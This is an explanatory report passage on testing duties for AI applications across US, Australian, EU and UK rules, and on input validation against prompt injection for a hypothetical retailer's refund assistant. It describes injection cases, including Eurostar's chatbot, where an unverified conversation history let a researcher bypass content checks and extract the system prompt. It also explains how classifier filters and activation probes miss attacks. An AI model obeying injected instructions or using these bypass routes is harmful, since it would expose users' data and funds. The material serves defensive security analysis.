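The federal testing duty that didn't cover VA's chat tools comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House memorandum numbered M-25-21. Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, sent it to federal agencies on 3 April 2025. Under the memo, agencies "must develop pre-deployment testing" only for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, people's civil rights, health, housing or access to government services.

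The memorandum lists 15 purposes for which agencies presume that AI is high-impact, including diagnosing and treating patients, making decisions about benefits, and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a particular use doesn't meet the definition must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing. For purposes not on the list, the agency decides whether the use meets the definition.

Whether a tool is labeled high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". A hospital could argue that the basis for a treatment is the doctor who corrects a drafted note, not the chat tool that drafted it. According to the memorandum, human oversight doesn't rule out the label, but AI can also be part of a high-impact process without its output being the principal basis for the decision. Two agencies could therefore defend different classifications of the same tool.

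The high-impact label also depends on what the output is for, not on what an attacker could do with the application. Suppose an agency has a document-search assistant that makes no decisions about people but can read confidential files and send email. The agency might reasonably conclude that the assistant isn't high-impact, yet a hostile document could make it send those files to a stranger.

The memorandum lists "adversarial evasion or manipulation" as a source of risk, but it doesn't instruct agencies to test for it by attacking the system, even when the AI is labeled high-impact. An agency could probably comply by measuring how often the AI makes mistakes with ordinary users. If the agency can't see the model, code or data, it may query the service and observe the outputs, or send evaluation data to the vendor, which then tests its own product and returns the results.

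Agencies can avoid the requirement in two ways. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but must report the waiver within 30 days and certify it again every year. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. The inspectors at the agriculture department finished gathering evidence in March 2026, before that deadline.

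A system labelled low-impact still needs security authorisation, because Vought treats labelling and authorisation as separate processes. An agency can correctly decide that a chatbot needs no AI testing under the memorandum and still break the rules by running it without authorisation.

### Harmful inputs and adversarial testing in Australia

Under *Statement 28* of the Australian government's standard for its agencies, agencies "must" test an AI system's safety measures by methods that include "testing for incorrect or harmful inputs". They "should" also do adversarial testing, "attempting to break security and privacy measures to identify weaknesses".

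Someone could carry out the required test by sending an assistant a list of damaged files, abusive messages and forbidden requests, and checking that it handles them. An adversarial tester has a goal, such as obtaining another customer's address, and changes approach after each failure. If the retailer were an Australian agency, it could arguably satisfy the "must" requirement by typing 200 harmful messages into the chat box, without sending a hostile email to the support mailbox.

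The statement's examples of attacks on a trained system are "input attack and evasion" and reverse engineering. Prompt injection would count as an input attack, but a team working through the examples might not think of it. Still, the statement's requirement to test harmful inputs is more specific than anything in M-25-21, and it isn't limited to systems with a particular risk label.

### The EU AI Act

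The AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires transparency from others, and leaves the rest unregulated. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. The résumé screener that Roy and colleagues attacked would probably be high-risk if an employer used it. The retailer's assistant probably wouldn't be, but the retailer would have to tell customers they were talking to a machine.

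*Article 15* of the EU AI Act sets a cybersecurity duty for high-risk systems, which must be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change what the systems do or produce. Their defences must include measures against inputs designed to make the model err, but only "where appropriate". The article doesn't specify how to achieve this resilience.

Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, high-risk systems "shall be tested" before they go on the market or into service. The tests must ensure that a system meets the requirements in that section of the Act, including Article 15's requirement that it resist attackers. A company would find that hard to show without attacking the system, so the two articles together come close to requiring adversarial testing. But they don't state how many attacks to try, through which inputs, or what success rate is acceptable.

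Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in the Act's wording on these subjects and tried to connect its legal terms with those of machine-learning research. They distinguish changes in a model's output caused by an adversary from those that occur naturally, for instance because real data differ from the data the developers used. A company that tests only for natural changes could report that its system is robust without knowing how it handles hostile inputs.

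Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and published for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). OWASP says its guide, the *AI Exchange*, shaped the draft security standard, so some of its advice may eventually carry legal weight in Europe.

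The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the member states' governments on 29 June, according to the final text from the Council of the EU (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as résumé screeners, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. An employer that starts using an untested screener in December 2026 therefore doesn't breach Article 9 or 15.

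Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Systemic risks come from the most capable models and could affect, for example, public health or security across the EU market. The Omnibus didn't postpone the obligations on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

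Article 55 is the clearest requirement for adversarial testing in any of these rules, but it does little for the retailer because it covers testing the model for dangers to society, not testing the application. A model's maker can comply in full without learning that a customer's application will refund £49 to anyone who emails the right message.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers applications more directly, but it is voluntary. In the code, "shall" means "a requirement for the voluntary Code". On 8 December 2025, ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted a European standard based on the code, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), with nearly identical wording. ETSI's drafting rules don't allow "must", so "shall" is the strongest verb in the standard too.

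Both documents divide responsibility between developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who deploy it. The retailer is both, because it built the assistant and runs it. Developers "shall" ensure that applications are tested as part of a security assessment before release. Operators "shall conduct testing prior to the system being deployed". Both groups "shall re-run evaluations on released models" that they intend to use, so the retailer couldn't rely on the model maker's results alone.

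Neither document explicitly requires red teaming. Both say that developers and operators "shall" design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, and a security assessment that included no attacks would be poor evidence of that. Independent testers with relevant skills and further security testing after a major update are only recommended ("should").

The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples of how to comply and allows other solutions. This flexibility helps small companies, but it also lets two companies claim to follow the code after very different tests.

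ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt its standard, but adoption doesn't make it law. Following the standard also doesn't give a company the AI Act's presumption of compliance, because the only harmonised standard published under the Act by October concerned quality management. ETSI's standard could still bind a supplier if a customer writes it into their contract.

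### Which duties fall on the model's maker and which on the deployer

| Rule | Model's maker | Organisation that builds or deploys the application |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | "Shall" conduct and document adversarial testing of the model | No testing duty under Article 55 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No duty to test other companies' applications | Whoever builds the system "shall" test it before release, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
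| US memorandum M-25-21 | No direct duty, though an agency may use a vendor's results | The agency "must" test high-impact AI before deployment |
| Australia's Statement 28 | No direct duty | The agency "must" test harmful inputs and "should" do adversarial testing |
| UK code and ETSI standard (voluntary) | "Shall" ensure that released models have undergone security testing | "Shall" test before deployment and "should" use independent testers |

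The AI Act calls the organisation that builds a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. A company that buys a finished screener is normally a deployer, and the testing duty stays with the seller. ETSI notes that a company can become a provider if it changes the system. A buyer that connects a purchased assistant to its own databases should therefore find out whether it has taken on the provider's duties.

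In December 2026, none of the five rules in the table legally requires the retailer to attack its assistant. The retailer may still have security duties under data protection law, because the assistant handles customers' addresses. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products, not deployments, applies in full from 11 December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to Constantin.

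### Why do organisations leave testing out?

The lack of a requirement to test can't fully explain why testing is left out. In April 2025, Cobalt announced that 95% of surveyed firms had tested their generative AI applications, though none of the rules above required private companies to do so at the time. Industry rules, such as those for card payments, may have required some of these tests, but many firms must have had other reasons. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, also describes efforts to test generative AI for vulnerabilities as "well established in industry" in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025).

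People offer at least seven explanations for missing tests. Auditors have documented some of the facts behind them, but they rarely prove that a particular test was never run, and without that proof they can't show why it was left out.

| Explanation | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk label | VA's chat tools fell outside the federal testing duty | Documented by an audit, as the reason no rule required a test |
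| Vendor assurances | Ontario relied on vendors' declarations, and 86% of organisations in a Cobalt survey deployed vendors' tools without proof of security testing | Documented by an audit and supported by a survey |
| Changes after approval | VA added web search to a chat tool after the inspectors' review; only 66% of organisations in a Cobalt survey tested regularly | The change is documented by an audit; a survey gives indirect support for missing retests |
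| Scarce skills | Cobalt blamed a lack of expertise for faults that customers didn't repair | Conjectured as a cause of missing tests |
| Cost | Skilled testers are expensive | Conjectured |
| Unclear ownership | AI risk and security often have separate approval processes | Conjectured |
| Trust in the model maker's tests | Makers publish impressive results | Conjectured |

The low-risk label probably explains a good deal of the missing testing in government and much less of it in business, where most applications never receive a formal label. Even in government, the label may partly be a result of haste. Inspectors at both the agriculture department and VA found that leaders had put introducing AI quickly ahead of controls. Officials in a hurry have a reason to prefer the label that requires the least work, although neither audit showed that anyone chose a label for that reason.

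Reliance on vendor assurances is the best-supported explanation, but it applies when an organisation buys a finished product. The retailer built its own assistant, so it would be tempted to trust the company that made the model, which probably did test it. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), GAO interviewed leading developers and found that they commonly use red teaming, yet acknowledge in their own documents that their models may remain open to prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning. A retailer that read those documents would have a reason to test its application. It is unknown whether many businesses treat the mention of red teaming as sufficient assurance, but a survey could ask them.

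Most of the evidence on cost concerns the companies that develop generative AI, rather than a retailer deciding whether to pay for a test. GAO says that defences require "significant resources to maintain" and that developers' incentives favour better performance over security. Automation has also made some testing cheaper. AgentLens audited each coding agent in under an hour, although experts still had to review its findings. Cost remains a plausible reason to skip a long manual test, but it is a weaker reason to do no testing at all.

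A lack of skills may be a bigger obstacle for small companies. The UK government wrote the guide to its code particularly to support small and medium-sized businesses, which suggests that it expected them to need help. Cobalt's own explanation was about repairs, which take different skills from testing. A developer can know how to fix a refund function without knowing how to attack a model, and a tester who is good at breaking login pages may never think to send the assistant a hostile email.

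Testing may be left out because it is unclear who is responsible for it. A security team may regard prompt injection as a fault in the model, while the AI team regards it as a security problem, and each assumes that the other has tested for it. This could happen in US agencies under M-25-21 because the official who accepts the risks of an AI use can be a different person from the one who authorises the information system. That possibility isn't evidence that such confusion has occurred, and an agency could avoid it by naming one person to commission the test.

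Unlike the other explanations, changes after approval can account for missing tests even when the organisation tested properly the first time. Its accurate report on the old version becomes misleading once the application changes, and an auditor who checks only whether a test exists will miss the problem.

An auditor could tell these explanations apart by asking who decided not to test, when, and what they knew. If that person cites the application's label, the classification rule needs attention. If nobody can say who should have decided, the problem is unclear responsibility for testing.

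### The case for lighter testing of low-stakes tools

Thorough testing can be a waste of money. Suppose the retailer's first chatbot only uses public help pages to answer questions. It can't see orders, send email or issue refunds. An attacker who takes control of it can get a silly answer, which might embarrass the retailer if a screenshot spreads. If a full adversarial test costs £10,000 and the worst plausible year of such incidents costs £2,000, the test costs more than it saves, even if it prevents all of them. The testers could spend that time on an application that handles medical records.

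Most of the rules reflect some version of this argument. Vought reminds agencies that their precautions should be "proportionate to the anticipated risk from its intended use". The UK government lets operators weigh the cost of a control against their tolerance for risk, and the AI Act leaves minimal-risk systems unregulated.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and asks too much even of high-risk systems. In Raposo's view, the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and only gave the EU more time. If high-risk duties are excessive, extending them to every help-page chatbot would be worse. Blanket duties could also produce bad tests, because a team required to test 80 harmless tools may run the same script on all of them and file the results unread.

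The argument is sound as long as the tool stays harmless, but applications tend to gain new functions. In spring the retailer connects its chatbot to the order database so customers can ask where their parcels are. In summer the chatbot starts reading the support mailbox. In autumn it gets the refund function, with a limit of £50. Each change looks small to its developers, but by winter strangers can email an agent that can pay out money. The retailer's only risk assessment still describes a chatbot that reads help pages. In a real case, VA's Copilot Chat gained web search after the inspectors' review.

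M-25-21 handles such growth better for tools that already have the high-impact label. Their impact assessments must include plans for reassessment after a "significant modification", which covers new functions and new purposes. A low-impact tool has no such assessment to update. The chief AI officer "may revisit" its classification at any time but doesn't have to. Agencies need to update their inventories of AI uses only once a year, so a tool that gains access to sensitive files could keep its old description for most of a year.

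The ETSI standard and the UK code have a better trigger. Under both, developers and operators "shall" address the security risks that arise when someone introduces or updates a setting or configuration option, whatever the system's risk category. This requires them to think about the change but not to test it, though the same trigger could be used for testing. The retailer could require a test whenever a developer gives the assistant a new tool, a new source of outside text or access to more private data, and skip it when someone corrects a spelling mistake in the returns policy.

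This keeps testing short for tools that really are low-stakes. Before launching the help-page chatbot, a developer could spend an afternoon confirming that it has no tools or private data and sending it a few dozen hostile messages. When connecting it to the order database, the developer would need to test whether one customer can see another's orders. Adding the refund function would require a full adversarial test that includes emails.

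## What can input validation stop, and where does it fail?

An adversarial test may show that a hostile email can trigger a refund, but the retailer still has to stop the next such email. Input validation means checking the form, source, permission and content of input before the model or a tool acts on it. Some of these checks are exact rules: ordinary code compares a number or an identity with a record and gives the same answer every time. Others are statistical judgements about whether a piece of text looks hostile, and those are sometimes wrong. A request to the retailer's assistant would meet the checks in roughly this order:

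| Check | Kind | At the retailer | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and permission | Exact | The lookup returns only the logged-in customer's orders | A dishonest request about the customer's own order |
| Size and rate | Exact | At most 2,000 characters per message and 20 messages an hour | A short hostile message |
| File type and encoding | Exact | An uploaded receipt really is an image | Hostile words in a genuine photograph |
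| Conversation history | Exact | Earlier messages match what the server recorded | Hostile text that the server recorded faithfully |
| Source labels | Exact to attach, statistical in effect | The model can see that an email came from outside | An instruction that the model follows despite the label |
| Input filter | Statistical | A classifier scores each message and email | Wording unlike the filter's training examples |
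| Tool arguments | Mostly exact | The refund function checks the amount and the order | A refund within the rules that nobody requested |

The input filter is the only check in the table designed to detect hostile meaning. The others limit what a message can do regardless of its meaning.

### Identity, size and file type

If the order lookup takes the customer number from the website's login session, and never from the model's text, a request for another customer's order returns nothing. Clever wording can't get past this check because the customer number doesn't depend on the wording. The check fails if a programmer leaves it out somewhere, or if there is no identity to check, as with the support mailbox. Anybody can write to the mailbox, and a sender can forge the address on an email, so the code should record the author as unverified even when the address matches a customer's.

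Limits on size and rate are just as exact once someone has chosen the numbers. They mainly control costs, but they also slow down an attacker who needs many attempts. In the earlier example of a 1% success rate, cutting an attacker from 100 attempts to 20 lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to 18%. If the limit is per account, however, an attacker with five accounts can still make 100 attempts.

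Input filters can also miss attacks in long inputs. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen prompt-injection filters as their documentation instructed. The filters read between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, and most were set up to cut off any text beyond their limit. A filter used this way does not check the end of a long email. The retailer could split the email and score each piece, but every piece adds a chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless ten-piece email with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6%.

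Code can open an uploaded file to confirm that it is an image, instead of trusting its name. It can also convert text to a standard set of characters, so that the filter and the model receive the same text. Disguised characters are a known way around filters. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested 405 disguised attacks, and the three filters they had trained caught between 97% and 99%. But the training data contained the same kinds of disguise, so the result doesn't show how the filters would handle a new kind.

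These checks don't help when a valid file contains hostile instructions. Kroll's testers obtained an automatic refund using an invoice that was a real image with hostile text on it. Invicti calls instructions hidden in images, audio or video a "mostly undefended vector".

### Conversation history and the Eurostar chatbot

A model doesn't store a conversation between calls, so the application must resend the earlier messages each time. If the customer's browser stores them and sends them back, the customer can change them. The server can prevent this by keeping its own copy, or it can attach a cryptographic signature to each message (a code computed from the message and a secret key) and reject any message whose signature no longer matches.

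The train operator Eurostar had a partial version of this check in its customer-service chatbot. Willing (2025), in *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, quotes a report by Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners. The browser sent the whole conversation to the server on every turn, and a signature could show that a message had passed the content checks. The server verified the signature of the latest message but not those of earlier messages.

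That gap let Donald get past the content checks and obtain the chatbot's system prompt and the name of the underlying model. The server also accepted conversation and message identifiers without validating them properly, and the chat window displayed web-page code from the model without sanitizing it. Donald reported that the injection exposed no other user's data. In City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar said that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that customer data was behind a login.

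Pen Test Partners reported the flaws on 11 June 2025 and followed up a week later, but got no reply to either message. After a colleague of Donald's contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn, it emerged that Eurostar had changed its reporting process and had no record of the disclosure. At one point Eurostar suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. Eurostar eventually made fixes, and Pen Test Partners published its findings in December.

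Willing writes that the security firm confirmed Eurostar's fixes before publication. But Donald, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025), didn't know whether Eurostar had "even fully fixed every issue".

The flaw in the history check shows that whatever testing Eurostar did of its chatbot was inadequate on this point, but it doesn't prove that the company did none. Eurostar didn't commission the work by Pen Test Partners that found the flaws, but it told City AM that it uses outside ethical hackers and had promptly addressed issues found in "early testing". Those hackers may have missed the flaw, or they may never have examined the chatbot.

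A developer of the red-teaming tool Promptfoo, who writes as mldangelo, disputes that most of the findings were vulnerabilities. mldangelo argues that a vulnerability requires an attacker to cross a security boundary and cause demonstrated harm. A user who bypassed the content checks of a public help chatbot could only steer the model with different text, and some AI companies publish their system prompts anyway. The unsanitized web-page code was a real bug, but Donald had shown it affecting only the tester's own browser. mldangelo recommends "not confusing guardrails with security".

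That is a fair assessment of the harm at Eurostar, but it depends on the chatbot having no powers. If the retailer's assistant, which can issue refunds, had the same gap, a customer might be able to insert a fake staff approval. Donald was also concerned about what would happen once such a chatbot could reach personal data. The repair takes little work at either stage, but it is easier before the retailer connects the refund tool.

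Lenovo's customer-service chatbot had a similar problem to Eurostar's. In August 2025, researchers found that injection combined with a web flaw in the chatbot could expose session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, according to the OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025). Lenovo has since repaired the vulnerability.

A verified history can still be harmful. If a hostile email influenced last month's conversation and the assistant stored a summary of it, the server's copy is authentic but still hostile.

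### Labels on retrieved text

The retailer's code fetches the emails, reviews and order notes, so it can reliably label each one with its source. *Agentic AI and Security* describes how agents typically wrap fetched text in a protective phrase such as "this is for information only". The label may still fail to stop an attack, because the model processes it in the same stream as the hostile text and can't always distinguish safe text from unsafe.

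Labels therefore lower the success rate of attacks but don't prevent all of them. In the hiring experiment described earlier, marking the résumé text sharply reduced successful attacks on most models, yet one model still followed instructions embedded in it.

Labels may be more dependable when a filter reads them. Sheltron, one of the filters in Liu's study, accepts a tag describing the text's source. On harmless records from simulated retail and airline customer service, it wrongly flagged 85.6% when the tag was "other" and 4.4% when the tag correctly identified the text as a tool's result. On a second set of simulated tasks, the correct tag reduced the false positive rate from 28.6% to 10.6%. But it didn't reliably help Sheltron catch attacks. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, the detection rate rose slightly on the first set, from 92.3% to 95.2%, and fell on the second,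 from 30.3% to 20.1%.

### How an input filter learns what to block

The simplest input filter is a list of forbidden phrases. Shire and Kim wrote one as a baseline, using keywords and patterns typical of attacks. It raised no false alarms on ordinary test messages, but it caught only 3.5% of the attacks. It also flagged 337 of 1,472 harmless messages that discussed security or instructions. A listed phrase always triggers the filter, but treating that phrase as a sign of an attack is still a guess.

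A trained filter learns the signs of an attack from examples. Shire and Kim built theirs as follows:

1. They collected 35,000 messages labelled hostile or harmless. They kept all rewordings of the same message in one group, so that a filter couldn't pass the test by recognising a near-copy from its training.
2. They used 27,093 messages for training. The simplest of their filters counts words and pairs of words and learns a weight for each. The strongest adapts DeBERTa, a small language model. Each filter gives a message a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it until hostile messages tend to score higher.
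3. They used another 3,989 messages to choose a threshold, the score above which the filter blocks a message. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002.
4. They measured the result on the remaining 3,918 messages and on several sets of deliberately difficult ones.

To compare thresholds, they used a measure called F<sub>1</sub>. If P is the share of flagged messages that really are hostile, and R is the share of hostile messages that the filter flags, then

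F<sub>1</sub> = 2PR/(P + R).

It reaches 1 only when the filter catches every attack and flags nothing else. Lowering the threshold raises R because more attacks score above it, but more honest customers' messages score above it too. With a threshold of 0.2, the retailer's filter may catch an unusual attack that scores 0.3 and also block a customer's angry complaint that scores 0.25. A threshold of 0.9 lets both through.

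The DeBERTa filter reached an F<sub>1</sub> of 0.988 on the ordinary test messages and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. But it wrongly flagged 31% of the 872 harmless messages that Shire and Kim chose from public collections for mentioning security, instructions or similar subjects, and 48% of the 600 harmless messages that the researchers had written to resemble attacks.

Changing the threshold didn't solve this. Shire and Kim found no threshold for any of the three trained filters that kept F<sub>1</sub> at 0.95 or more while flagging no more than 10% of the 872 public messages. The lowest average false positive rate that any filter achieved at that F<sub>1</sub> was 22.6%. The scores suggest that this is because the filters misclassified many harmless messages with high confidence. In one training run, about a third of the difficult harmless messages scored 0.9 or higher.

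The researchers then added harmless messages that looked like attacks to the training data. This eliminated almost all false alarms on messages they had written themselves, but most of the false alarms on messages from public collections remained. Examples closer to the public messages might have helped more, but the researchers didn't test that.

These rates come from messages chosen to be hard, so they don't predict how many of the retailer's customers a filter would block. Most customers asking about kettles won't use words that the filter has learned to associate with attacks. But the retailer may also sell smart locks, and a customer who asks how to override the old access code is using those words.

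### Why most alarms are false

Even a filter with a low false positive rate can raise mostly false alarms, because hostile messages are rare. Suppose the retailer receives 1,000,000 messages, 100 of them hostile, and its filter catches 90% of the hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The filter would then flag 90 hostile messages and 9,999 harmless ones.

The filter catches 90 attacks and misses 10. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages, or 1%. Of its 10,089 alarms, 90 are real, or about one in 112. At two minutes per alarm, one person would need 336 hours to review them all, or about nine working weeks. If the filter blocks messages automatically instead, it stops 9,999 harmless messages along with the 90 attacks.

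In general, if b is the share of messages that are hostile, s the share of those that the filter catches, and f its false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

sb/(sb + f(1 − b)).

With b at one in 10,000, f would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for half the alarms to be real. If 1% of messages were hostile, nearly half of the original filter's alarms would be real. The same filter could therefore be useful on a channel under heavy attack and a nuisance on a quiet one, so the retailer needs separate estimates of b for the chat box and the mailbox.

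Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. The filter in this example classifies 99.0% of messages correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

False alarms block more work when the application is an agent, because the filter may also screen every record that a tool returns. Liu counted a task as blocked if the filter flagged any of its harmless tool results. In one set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks, a widely used open filter, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of individual harmless results, which blocked 69.1% of the tasks. Another filter, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a harmless message confirming a password change.

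### How filters perform on unfamiliar data

Liu tested whether a filter's score on a public benchmark predicts how it behaves inside an agent. The study used two simulated agent environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which include the correct sequence of tool calls for every task. Liu replayed those calls without a language model and recorded the results, which were harmless because they contained no planted attacks. Liu then inserted published attack texts, replayed the same calls, and labelled a result as hostile if it differed from the clean version.

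τ-bench includes a simulated shop, and Liu put the attacks in its product names, which a marketplace seller could write. The third test, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and programming answers. The detection rates below use thresholds that let each filter wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs. The false positive rates use the filters' default thresholds.

| Filter | Harmless τ-bench results wrongly flagged | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
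|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 11.0% | 52.7% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.0% | 57.9% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 46.2% | 15.2% | 72.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 4.4% | 95.2% | 20.1% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.0% | 90.8% | 73.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.7% | 100.0% | 82.2% | 37.7% |

The filter that performed best on BIPIA caught 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo. Across all fifteen filters, the rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were practically uncorrelated (0.01). False positive rates were much more consistent between the two agent environments, with a rank correlation of 0.67, and developers can measure them without any attack examples.

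Training data seems to explain the pattern. PIGuard's training set contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs. It also contained 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in the product names, but as short prompts, not inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results containing an attack text from its training set and 55.8% of those containing a new one, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs caught the most attacks in both agent environments. It had been trained on text laid out like an agent's tool results, and Liu's search of five sources of its training data found none of the attack texts from the three tests.

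The newest filters did well, and the retailer should take these results seriously. But the 100% comes from 62 published attack texts in one kind of field, and Liu chose each threshold on the test data, which favours the filters. Liu also found that nearly every filter missed most of the BIPIA attacks meant to make the model do an unrelated, harmless-looking task. Product names may be easier or harder to screen than the emails and courier messages the retailer's assistant reads.

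The false positive rate also depends heavily on who is writing. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of Liu's 1,533 harmless retail and airline records, but 15% of the harmless security-related messages that Shire and Kim assembled. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which presents a filter against jailbreaks, reports false positive rates on another set of harmless prompts: 1.6% for its own filter, 0.6% for Prompt Guard, 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4.

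At those rates, the million messages in the earlier example would produce about 1,000 to 22,000 false alarms. A low false-positive rate isn't enough to recommend a filter, since one that misses every attack can also have no false positives. The retailer should measure both false positives and missed attacks on its own customers' messages and its own tool results.

### Detectors that read the model's internal signals

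Some researchers have tried to avoid the weaknesses of filters that examine only text by using the model's internal activity instead. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. If these numbers represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones, a simple classifier, called a probe, might learn to detect the difference.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this idea on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with between 4 billion and 72 billion parameters. For a prompt p with T tokens and a model with L layers, they took the numbers that the last layer produces for the last token,

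r = h<sub>T</sub><sup>L</sup>(p),

and trained a classifier to map r to 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. The classifier, a support vector machine, looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups.

When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, the probes' accuracy always exceeded 98%. Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on two collections of malicious prompts not used in training. The probes detected between 0% and 30.5% of the prompts in one collection and between 0.4% and 43.4% in the other. Probes on larger models did no better. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma scored 99.4% on data from the training collections but detected none of the malicious prompts in one of the new collections.

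Three further experiments examined what the probes had learned:

- The researchers trained a naive Bayes classifier, an old and simple method that only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100%, and was mostly above 95%. The probes had needed little more than vocabulary to do well.
- They replaced the dangerous words in malicious prompts with harmless ones and kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became a question about making bread. The probes correctly recognised only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers reworded the same harmless content in a different style, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.
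- They tried harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the style and vocabulary of particular collections rather than harmfulness. Changing the layer or the type of classifier didn't fix this. Yet three of the models could make the distinction the probes missed, answering correctly at least 96.5% of the time when asked whether a prompt was safe.

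However, each probe was trained on only one harmless collection and one malicious collection, with at most 500 prompts from each. The study doesn't rule out that a probe trained on dozens of varied collections would generalise better. It also concerns requests for harmful content, so it is more relevant to jailbreaks than to injection. An injected sentence asking for a refund isn't harmful in itself, so even a probe that truly detected harmfulness might miss it.

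Asking a general-purpose model to check for attacks is also an incomplete defense. Liu gave two such models the user's request and a tool's result, and asked whether the result was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. At a 1% false positive rate, the models caught between 54% and 78% of attacks in the two agent environments, fewer than the best dedicated filters, despite being much larger.

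### A proposal for validating agents

*Mitigating the OWASP Top 10 For Large Language Models Applications* (Fasha, Sowan and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving this job to a separate agent. In its three-agent design, a commander receives the customer's message and passes it to a security agent, which retrieves the organisation's written policies and decides whether the message complies. If it does, a business agent writes an answer. The security agent checks that answer too, and the commander can send it back for rewriting a fixed number of times. The design also includes access control, rate limits, logging and software updates.

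The surrounding parts are standard and sensible. An advantage of the security agent over a trained filter is that the retailer could change its behaviour by editing a policy document instead of collecting thousands of examples. The agent could also tell the customer which rule a message had broken.

Fasha and colleagues haven't tested whether their design stops attacks. They call it an initial blueprint and leave its implementation and testing to future work. They ran two demonstrations, neither of which included an attack. In the first, they gave five language models a two-rule policy and a user's request for a username and password, and all five correctly rejected the request. In the second, a pair of agents read a university's data policy and correctly answered that staff couldn't disclose certain protected data. Both demonstrations used a plainly worded question to which the right answer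 was no, so a system that rejected everything would have passed.

The design also has gaps that a test would probably expose. In the workflow as described, the security agent checks the customer's message and the final answer, but no step checks the documents the business agent retrieves. A malicious email in the retailer's mailbox would reach the business agent unexamined. The security agent is also a language model that processes the attacker's text, so an attacker could try to manipulate it too. Every request requires at least two additional model calls, which makes unbounded consumption more expensive.

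The paper builds on OWASP's 2023 list, which two later editions have replaced. It relies on input validation to address supply chain risks, but validation comes too late to stop them. The proposal could cover some of the ten risks, but the paper gives no evidence of how well.

### Checking the tool call

The last check comes after the model has read everything and produced a tool call, such as a refund of £45 on a particular order. By this stage the code no longer has to interpret a customer's message. It has an amount and an order number, and it can compare both with the retailer's records. The refund function can require that:

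- the amount is a positive number of pounds, no greater than 50;
- the order belongs to the logged-in customer;
- the courier has delivered the order;
- earlier refunds on the order, plus this one, don't exceed what the customer paid or the £50 limit.

The last rule stops the assistant from paying £49 ten times on one order. All four rules still work even if every earlier check has failed and the model is following an attacker's instructions.

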